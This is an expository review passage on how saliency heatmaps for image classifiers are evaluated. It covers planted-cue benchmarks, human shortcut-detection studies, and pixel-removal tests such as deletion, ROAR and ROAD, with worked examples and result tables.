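A planted-answer test makes it possible to mark heatmaps right or wrong, which ordinary photographs do not allow. The experimenter builds the images, the labels or the network so that the prediction depends on a known feature, then checks whether heatmaps mark that feature. (Yona and Greenfeld's built tasks also worked this way.)

Making sure that the network uses what the experimenter planted is the hard part. Suppose someone stamps a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer. A network could reach perfect accuracy from the watermark alone, but it might still use the tumours. In that case, a heatmap that does not highlight the watermark would be correct.

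### Making the original labels worthless

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, close this loophole by making a planted alteration the only clue to the label. They took photographs of two bird species, assigned the labels by coin toss, and then altered only the images labelled positive. The alteration was a watermark, a blur around the edges, a darker centre, or a stripe with shifted colours or noise. Since the species doesn't predict the label, a network that ignores the alteration is right about half the time. Its chance of getting at least 190 of 200 test images right is about $10^{-44}$.

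They trained 100 networks in this way, each on a random pair of similar species with a random alteration, and examined the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. For each heatmap with scores $s_i$, they computed the share of all importance that falls in the region $F$ where the alteration can appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

A network can recognise a negative image by its missing watermark, so a map that highlights the empty region $F$ in an unaltered image may correctly show what the network used.

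A good map should score close to 100%, but none of the five methods (gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP) did so consistently. GradientSHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions covering 40% of the image, where a random map would score 40%. The maps often marked a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. This happens with LIME because hiding a superpixel can remove a watermark but cannot add one. Making the alteration more visible did not reliably improve scores, except for GradientSHAP with watermarks.

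A low score does not always mean that a person would miss the feature, however, because faint speckle over a large area can add up to much of the map's total attribution. If a watermark covers 4% of an image and each of its pixels has ten times the attribution of a pixel elsewhere, a reader would see it at once, but the map scores only $0.4/(0.4+0.96) = 29\%$.

### Gradients in the empty block

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a simpler task called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains the same pattern of lines in every image. The digit is on top in half of the images. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

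Gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks still highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps also mark places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks with the digit always on top, and the gradient maps of these networks highlighted only the digit. Adversarially trained networks gave clean maps even when the digit's position varied.

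They also proved that leakage can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, a signal appears in one of several possible blocks, and the other blocks contain only noise. A classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes can have a gradient that is equally large in every block where the signal could appear, and zero in the blocks where it never does.

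A weighted sum is enough to see why. Suppose the score is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and the signal, a 1, is in the second place this time:

| Method | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient map | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion or LIME, with zero as fill value | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient map correctly shows where a small change would move the score, but BlockMNIST tests whether a map shows which part of a particular image produced its score. Objects also vary in position across real photographs, so the conditions for leakage are common.

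### Pasted objects and severed connections

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used more natural pictures. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images, each with an object from one of ten classes, such as a dog, pasted into a scene from one of ten classes, such as a bamboo forest. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each needed:

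| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The dog matters much more to the object network than to the other network, although the test does not show exactly how important it is to either. A good method should therefore give the dog more importance in the object network. Among the heatmap methods, Grad-CAM's maps differed most between the two networks, while guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed.

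In a second test, Yang and Kim used the scene network to compare each scene with and without the pasted object. The object's region should score lower when the object is present, because the object hides useful scenery. Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps most often gave it a lower score. The third test used a dog-shaped patch optimized so that adding it barely changed the network's output. Most of the other methods still gave the region much more importance in over 80% of images. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are especially prone to this because they multiply by the input.

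*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) ensures that the correct answer is known by changing the network instead of the data. Its images are grids of four photographs from different classes. In the ordinary version of the test, the grid pointing game, a heatmap for one class should mark the photograph of that class, but all four photographs can affect the score. In the stricter version, DiFull, each photograph passes through the network's spatial layers separately and has its own classification head, so the other three cannot affect its score. An intermediate version, DiPart, only partly limits which photographs can affect a score. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses the same settings.

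The expected results in DiFull follow from each method's formula. The gradient and the occlusion score are exactly zero at every pixel of a disconnected photograph. LIME's coefficients there would be zero with infinitely many equally weighted copies, but a finite sample leaves some noise. Grad-CAM can fail badly. Suppose a feature map for fur has the value 1 on a connected cat and 2 on a disconnected dog. The derivative of the cat score is 1 at the cat and 0 at the dog, and Grad-CAM averages these into a single weight of 0.5. Its map is then 0.5 at the cat and 1 at the dog, so it is brightest at the dog, which has no effect on the cat score. LayerCAM, which uses a separate weight for each cell, gives 1 at the cat and 0 at the dog.

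Grad-CAM's good results on BAM are consistent with this. The networks there were ResNet-50s, which average each feature map over all positions before the last layer. The derivative is therefore the same at every position, and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging it. The danger is greater in networks that treat positions differently, such as VGG with its fully connected layers.

Three further benchmarks use computer-drawn images. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), pairs scenes of simple solid shapes with questions, such as what colour a certain cube is, and checks whether the heatmap marks the object asked about. Identifying the cube may require information about other objects, so the benchmark also has masks that include them. FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), consists of cartoon birds with interchangeable beaks, wings and feet, so an experimenter can redraw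 a bird without its beak, instead of covering the beak with a grey patch, and measure how much the score changes. XAI-TRIS, by Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), places shapes like Tetris pieces in noisy backgrounds. Popular methods often did no better on it than random maps or edge detectors.

### Faults in the data, the network and the test images

People often make heatmaps because they suspect that something is wrong with a network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) therefore planted four faults and checked whether heatmaps revealed them.

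The first planted flaw was a misleading background. The training set had every bird pasted onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and the trained network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal. Each heatmap was then compared with two masks. The strict mask treats only the background as relevant. The relaxed mask weights the strict one by the explanation method's own heatmap of the background without the animal.

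To create the fault in the test images, the researchers fed pictures of clothing to networks trained on other kinds of images. The last two columns compare the maps from a network trained on digits with maps of the same pictures from a network trained on clothing.

| Method | Background: SSIM with strict mask | Background: SSIM with relaxed mask | Clothing: SSIM | Clothing: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
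| Gradient map | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| VarGrad (variance of noisy gradients) | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can reveal the misleading background. The scores with both masks support this for most methods, but VarGrad scores best with one mask and nearly worst with the other. The relaxed mask is weak evidence because it is partly made from the map it is used to score. The strict mask is also questionable, because Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these images also did well on the animals alone, so a map that marks the dog may not be wrong. Even an empty background contains information about the dog if it has a dog-shaped hole.

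In the clothing test, many maps from the wrong network looked similar to those from the right one, although their pixel rankings were unrelated. Someone checking by eye could easily miss that the network had never been trained on clothing.

To test for wrong labels, they flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps for the mislabelled images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The maps were very similar for every method (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99). However, the network trained with the wrong labels reached only about 93% training accuracy. If that figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the network may have failed to learn up to two thirds of them, and the maps for those images should then be similar. In the remaining test, they scrambled the network's weights. Guided backpropagation and its relatives again failed to reveal the fault when only the upper layers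 were scrambled.

They then asked 54 people, over 80% of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predicted breeds and one kind of heatmap, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend selling the network. These are the mean ratings for a normal network and for one trained with a different background for each breed:

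| Heatmap shown | Normal network | Network trained on misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.8 | 3.1 |

With gradient maps and SmoothGrad, participants became more sceptical of the faulty network, although some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it no lower than the normal network. They rejected networks with scrambled weights or random training labels much more firmly, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Most people can tell a pug from a beagle, so this result might not carry over to X-rays. No group worked without heatmaps, so the study cannot show how much the maps added.

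### Looking for a shortcut nobody has mentioned

Unlike auditors of real models, the experimenters in the background test knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) separated cases where the shortcut is known in advance from cases where it isn't. They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. For the faulty networks, they added a shortcut to the images of one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", stripes or a blurred background.

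They checked without heatmaps that the networks used the shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that each network had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class. They classed a network as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it happened less than 10% of the time for every class and shortcut.

The next table shows the SSIM between heatmaps of tagged images and a map that marks only the tag. High values are correct for the faulty networks and false alarms for the clean ones.

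| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, clean | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Across all three tasks, the clean networks scored between 0.41 and 0.81. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods tend to mark the tag even when the network does not rely on it. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because most of the correct map is blank, and any heatmap that is blank in the same places gets a higher SSIM score. Comparing the networks is more informative. On the dog pictures, the faulty and clean networks have such similar scores that a highlighted tag does little to show which kind of network produced it, and for gradient maps the clean network scores higher.

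Blurred backgrounds were harder to detect. In the paper's main results, the faulty networks' maps had an SSIM of only 0.13 to 0.35 with the correct map. But another table reports 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure on hand X-rays, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

A user who does not know about the tag may examine only images without it, and even a perfectly faithful map of those images cannot highlight it. If one image in a hundred has the tag, a user who examines 20 at random has an 18% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance requires 299 images. The user must also generate a map for the right class and then recognise the bright patch as a problem rather than noise. A blur is harder to identify than a tag, because a map that highlights the background does not show which property of the background matters.

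To test whether maps of untagged images reveal the fault, the study compared maps from faulty and clean networks. For hand X-rays, the structural similarity (SSIM) between them was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The first three methods had low values, so their maps did differ. But maps from two clean networks might differ as much, and the study did not measure this. An auditor also usually has no second network for comparison.

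*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing them. But a person might not notice the differences a computer can measure between heatmaps.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told one group about possible shortcuts and the other nothing. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, with one of three kinds of explanation or with predictions alone. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures, and influence functions list the training images that affected a prediction most. These are the median ratings:

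| Explanation | Not told, clean | Not told, faulty | Told, clean | Told, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were told about the shortcuts and used TCAV rejected the faulty network. SmoothGrad helped somewhat, since its users rated the faulty network 3, one point lower than the clean one, even without a warning. But a 3 is not a rejection, and the warning did not lower it. One-point differences may also be unreliable, because people who had been warned and saw only predictions rated the faulty network higher than the clean one. Neither study tested occlusion, and only the first included LIME.

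Heatmaps therefore worked best when people already suspected the tag, which is when they needed heatmaps least. Anyone with that suspicion can add the tag to a hundred images and count how many predictions change, the same check used to identify the faulty networks. People can still use a heatmap to find something to test.

### Do artificial tests carry over?

Recent benchmarks put the planted answer on firmer ground, often by making the task more artificial. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that synthetic data are not enough, because different networks can solve the same task with different features, and so it pairs its data with models written by hand. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the network with a formula. If $G$ is the set of pixels on the object and $S$ the set of visible pixels, the score is

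$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

The correct map is then certain, but the test is very easy because the score is a plain sum over pixels. Given the same patches, occlusion and unpenalised LIME both assign each patch exactly its share of the object, so the benchmark mainly measures how well the patches follow the object's outline. It cannot test how a method handles redundant evidence, and it cannot include Grad-CAM because there is no network.

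*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) still uses a trained network, but places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds do not predict the shape, so the benchmark counts any importance assigned to them as an error. Some shapes are very small, which is hard for methods that produce coarse maps. As with the pet photographs, a faithful map can score badly if the network uses only part of the object. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews other designs, including mosaics of several classes and hand-written functions of image features such as the area of a region.

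The main objection to all these tests is that planted cues may not resemble natural ones. A hospital tag has sharp edges and a fixed position, while a natural shortcut may be a slight contrast difference across the whole image, mixed with real evidence. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current tests might not transfer to real situations. Yang and Kim accept that success on their benchmark does not guarantee success on natural images, but argue that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones.

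A failure on a planted test suggests that a method will also fail on ordinary images if the cause of the failure exists there too. The cause of feature leakage does, because objects appear in different positions in real images. The cause of Grad-CAM's problem with disconnected photographs exists only in some network designs. A good result is weaker evidence of how a method will perform elsewhere, since success with a planted watermark did not predict success with a planted blur or change of colour.

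Zhou and colleagues suggest first trying the planned explanation method on a separate network trained so that it must use a known cue. The images can come from the real task, so only the cue is artificial. The auditor should also try the method on a network that does not use the cue. Suppose the heatmap marks a watermark in 90% of images when the network uses it and in 60% when it does not. An auditor who thought there was a 10% chance that the real network uses the watermark should raise that estimate to only about 14% after seeing the watermark highlighted in one image.

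## Removing the highlighted pixels, and whether that test can be trusted

Tests with planted answers require specially built images or networks. For ordinary photographs, researchers usually score a heatmap by removing the pixels it ranks highest and running the network again. If the prediction depends on those pixels, the score for the predicted class should fall quickly.

### From a heatmap to a curve

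The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels or patches by their heatmap score.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with a fill value and record the new class probability.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve. A small area is good.

Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

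Suppose a photograph of a dog has four patches. Map 1 ranks them head, body, grass, sky, and map 2 ranks them in the opposite order. The table shows the probability of "dog" during deletion:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Map 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

Averaging each pair of neighbouring values, adding up the averages and dividing by the number of steps gives the area. For map 1, the area is $(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.25$.

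Insertion with map 1 produces the pictures in the second row in reverse order, because restoring the head first gives the same pictures as removing it last. With the same fill, insertion is therefore equivalent to deleting the least important pixels first. It mainly tests whether the bottom of the ranking is right, while deletion tests the top, so the two can disagree. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) show an image for which the best of four maps is one variant of Integrated Gradients under deletion and another under insertion.

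### Missing evidence or an unfamiliar image

When the highlighted pixels are removed, the classifier's probability can fall because the evidence is gone or because the image looks unfamiliar, as with occlusion and LIME. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of this unfamiliarity. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and only about 13 of the 76 points lost can be attributed to removing information.

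As a precaution, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) masks at most 15% of the pixels, because the results become less representative as the image becomes less like a real photograph. This limits the problem, but even a few black patches can confuse a network.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues propose a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the mean colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each setting.

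Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than an edge detector or a random ranking, and usually did worse than the random ranking. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants of it, VarGrad and one that squares each noisy map before averaging, did far better than random. Squaring the maps without adding noise helped only slightly.

ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one that the heatmaps explain, so its results don't necessarily mean that the basic methods don't work. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR therefore measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than how well it explains the particular model.

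Hooker and colleagues use an artificial example to justify retraining the model after features are removed. In the example, four of 16 features contain a signal about the label, and all 16 share a source of noise. By their standard, the worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. Removing those 12 quickly lowers a linear model's accuracy if the model isn't retrained, but a retrained model stays accurate until all 12 are gone.

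They take this as evidence that the test without retraining is wrong, but the original model does depend on the 12 features. These features are suppressors, which the model can use to subtract the shared noise. The retrained model cancels the noise with the remaining four features instead. Both tests are right, because retraining measures where the dataset's information is and deletion without retraining measures what the original model needs.

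### What the shape of the hole gives away

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn from the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap marks the object, so the test removes it, and the retrained network gets the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good heatmap gets a bad score.

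The positions of the removed pixels can themselves reveal what an image shows. One network was trained only on the masks, which are black-and-white pictures of which pixels had been removed. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. Some methods may therefore have done badly on ROAR because their masks contained a recognisable outline of the object.

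The remedy of Rong and colleagues, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours plus a little noise:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, a computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

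With the mean colour as fill, eight heatmap methods ranked by removing the most important pixels first showed almost no correlation (−0.01) with their ranking when the least important pixels were removed first. With the new fill, the rank correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also no longer made much difference. Rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the computing time to less than 1% of ROAR's.

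Agreement between the two orders is encouraging, but it does not show that the common ranking is right. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another influence, which affects both tests. They removed pixels from photographs of 200 bird species in two ways that have nothing to do with any network, and retrained each time:

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
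|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, one random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a whole missing object, such as a bird, in this way. Whether a method does "better than random" therefore depends heavily on the kind of random ranking used. The success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad is also harder to interpret, because Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods removed whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels.

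Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps without using the image or the network. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing raised its own method's ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM's.

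Song and colleagues correctly conclude that a better score does not prove that a map is more informative, since blurring a map can improve its score but cannot add information about the network. The improvement may still be valid. Turning a map upside down adds no information either, yet it would rightly improve the score of a map that someone had stored upside down. Blurring may also help legitimately, by averaging out speckle so that the important region ranks first. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias, because they contain no information that blurring could bring out.

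Developers of new methods still rely on these tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (May 2026) introduces a variant of integrated gradients that did well on insertion, deletion and ROAD. The paper adds three measures of how well the maps overlap with the object, and calls the combined results triangulated evidence of faithfulness. But the removal tests can share a bias towards compact regions, and overlap with the object measures plausibility rather than faithfulness unless the network uses the whole object.

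### Changing pixels without blanking them out

Another way to avoid strange images is to change the pixels only slightly. Nieradzik and colleagues make an adversarial copy of the image by changing every pixel slightly to mislead the network. They then swap pixels between the two versions in the order given by the heatmap. The image looks like a photograph throughout. They compared 16 methods on 15 combinations of network and dataset, and SmoothGrad ranked first.

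This result seems to contradict ROAR, where SmoothGrad did no better than random. Part of the explanation may be in how the adversarial copy is made. With a loss $\ell$ and a step size $\epsilon$, the standard attack changes pixel $i$ by $\epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\partial \ell / \partial x_i)$. For small steps, restoring that pixel changes the loss by about

$$\epsilon\,\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

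For very small steps, the best possible ranking is then the gradient map in absolute values, so the test naturally gives good scores to gradient-based methods. Nieradzik and colleagues report that a stronger attack gave the same results, but that attack also uses gradients.

With inpainting, the score may again depend on what the software adds. To check for this, *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeats the whole experiment with a second, very different inpainting model. Its main conclusions, about 19 models that describe scenes in words, held with both. The same check would suit classifiers, though two inpainting models can still fill gaps in similar ways, for example by putting grass in every gap in a lawn.

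In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) instead continue training the network with one randomly chosen patch removed from half the images, so that the test images resemble its training images. The patch is chosen independently of the image, so its position gives no information about the class. They then remove one patch at a time, record how far the class score falls, and compute the rank correlation between these falls and the heatmap's total for each patch.

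Training a ResNet-50 on images with patches removed barely changed its accuracy on intact images, from 76.1% to 76.9%. On images missing their most damaging patch, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, so the loss from removing that patch shrank by about a third. Some of this improvement may have come from the network learning to use other evidence, in which case the test scores explanations of a slightly different network. But every heatmap method is tested on the same network, unlike in ROAR.

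### Testing the tests

Without a known answer, nobody can check directly whether a removal test measures faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues instead borrowed a check from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. A test that gives inconsistent results cannot be measuring what it should, just as an exam is no use if the ranking of the students depends on who marks it. Here the heatmap methods are the students and each image is an examiner. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the examiners agree:

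$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give a value of 1, and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues used a network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, four heatmap methods and an edge detector. The highest alpha for any version of the tests was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. Other choices mattered as well:

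- **Fill value:** when the most important pixels went first, gradient times input won with the mean colour as fill, and SHAP won with random colours.
- **Order of removal:** starting with the least important pixels reversed the ranking of the methods, and the edge detector was among the best.

They have a convincing explanation for part of this. Painting the pixels along an edge in the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove it, so a map that correctly marks edges scores badly when the most important pixels are removed first. Such maps also give low scores to large areas of even colour, which can be painted over without much loss, so they do well when the least important pixels are removed first.

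Alpha could also be low because one method really is better for frogs and another for trucks, so that even a perfect test would rank them differently from image to image. An average score would still be a poor guide to which heatmap to believe for the next image. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied one network and one dataset, and that their results show these problems can occur, not that they always do.

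*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applied the same check to mosaic tests, which resemble the grid pointing game and measure how much of the heatmap's importance falls on photographs of the right class. For a ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on ImageNet as a whole, but for a smaller VGG network it stayed below 0.6.

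These mosaic scores are more consistent than the removal scores of Tomsett and colleagues, but consistency alone does not make them trustworthy. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method that assigned all importance to a single pixel in the correct photograph would get a perfect score. They also describe a regress in which researchers use heatmaps to check the network, metrics to check the heatmaps, and reliability statistics to check the metrics, without a known answer at any level.

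Useless heatmaps provide a firmer test of the metrics, because they should rank last. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared three useless heatmaps (random numbers, an edge detector and a round blob in the middle of the image) with nine real methods, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked the three useless heatmaps last. Two versions of the deletion test gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50.

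That failure happens because scattered black pixels create an image unlike any photograph, so the probability falls quickly wherever they land. The blob is a less clear case, since many photographs show their subject in the middle, and a blob may mark it better than a poor heatmap does.

Stassin and colleagues also compared rankings made with black, white and two kinds of random fill. The agreement between them (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones) was sometimes below 0.2 when the test removed single pixels, but always above 0.85 when it removed whole patches. Despite this consistency, the patch version was one of the two versions that ranked random numbers highly.

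In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) compare methods across metrics and conclude that existing evaluations rest on implicit assumptions and do not compare heatmaps fairly or meaningfully. That seems right for rankings based on one fill and one order of removal, but it is too strong for a method that beats suitable controls by a wide margin under several fills.

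### A breast MRI study

The choice of fill can decide whether a heatmap appears to work. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They had 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and used 116 for testing. The network was right 57% of the time.

They removed patches in steps of 5% and replaced them in four ways. Black and white were values far outside the range of real scans, and a third fill was the darkest value in the scan itself. Attention masking does not paint over the patch. It blocks the patch inside the transformer, so that no other part of the calculation can use it. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

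| Replacement | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM heatmaps were only 0.008 better than a random ranking when the test used black patches, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The same heatmaps were 0.176 better than random when the test used attention masking instead.

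Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between these two tests, but the random ranking's score did, because black patches ruin the prediction wherever they are. With black patches, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358. A three-class network whose output no longer depends on the scan would average about one third, so this network probably stopped responding to the scan after only a few black patches.

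Under black fills, methods performed much like random masking, as Poolpol and colleagues say of fixed-intensity fills in general. Their claim holds less well for white, and it is wrong for the darkest value in the scan, which separated Grad-CAM from the random ranking almost as well as attention masking did. The top of the ranking changed very little, although they emphasise that the ranking changed. The same two methods led under all four replacements, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. Changes lower in the ranking are hard to judge because the paper gives a method named GMAR two scores, 0.412 and 0.445, for what seems to be the same attention-masking test.

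The study's other comparison concerns what the heatmaps know about the class. Attention weights alone produce the same map for every class, while Grad-CAM produces a different one for each. To compare the two groups on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues made versions of the class-specific methods that average over all three classes. With attention masking, the scores were:

| Method | One map per class | Averaged over classes |
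|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Attention in the last layer | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

Grad-CAM lost most of its lead over the random ranking (0.512) and fell behind plain attention. Much of its advantage therefore came from being given the class to explain, and earlier comparisons between Grad-CAM and attention maps partly compared answers to different questions. This is no reason to avoid Grad-CAM when asking why a scan was called malignant, since that question is about one class. The averaged version also uses absolute gradients, unlike the original, so averaging may not account for the whole loss.

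The heatmaps' appearance was a poor guide to these scores. Most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant case, yet their scores differed widely. In scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced quite different heatmaps but scored about the same. The study used a single network of moderate accuracy and 116 test scans, so it cannot establish which method is best for breast MRI in general.

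### Scoring occlusion with occlusion

A removal test is itself a kind of occlusion, so it is not a neutral test of heatmaps made by covering parts of the image. The clearest case is the single-patch test of Hesse and colleagues. If an occlusion map is made with the same patches, fill and class score as the test, its values are the same ones the test treats as correct, so its rank correlation with them is 1 by construction. In an ordinary deletion test, if an occlusion map is made with matching settings, the first patch removed is always the one whose removal lowers the class score most.

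An occlusion map and a deletion test can share an error when both black out pixels. If a network classifies blackened grass as a television screen, the occlusion map marks the grass as important. The deletion test then blackens the grass early, the probability of the original class falls, and the test appears to confirm the map. RISE's very low deletion scores in the wafer study may partly have the same cause, because RISE also masks the image.

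The circle is not completely closed, because deletion removes several patches together. Take the earlier picture with two patches that each give the dog away, and add a third that doesn't matter. Occlusion gives all three a score of zero, so their order is arbitrary, while LIME puts the two useful patches first:

| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
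| Useful, useful, irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Useful, irrelevant, useful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |

Deletion can therefore reveal that the occlusion map missed the redundant evidence. The single-patch test cannot, because covering any one patch changes nothing.

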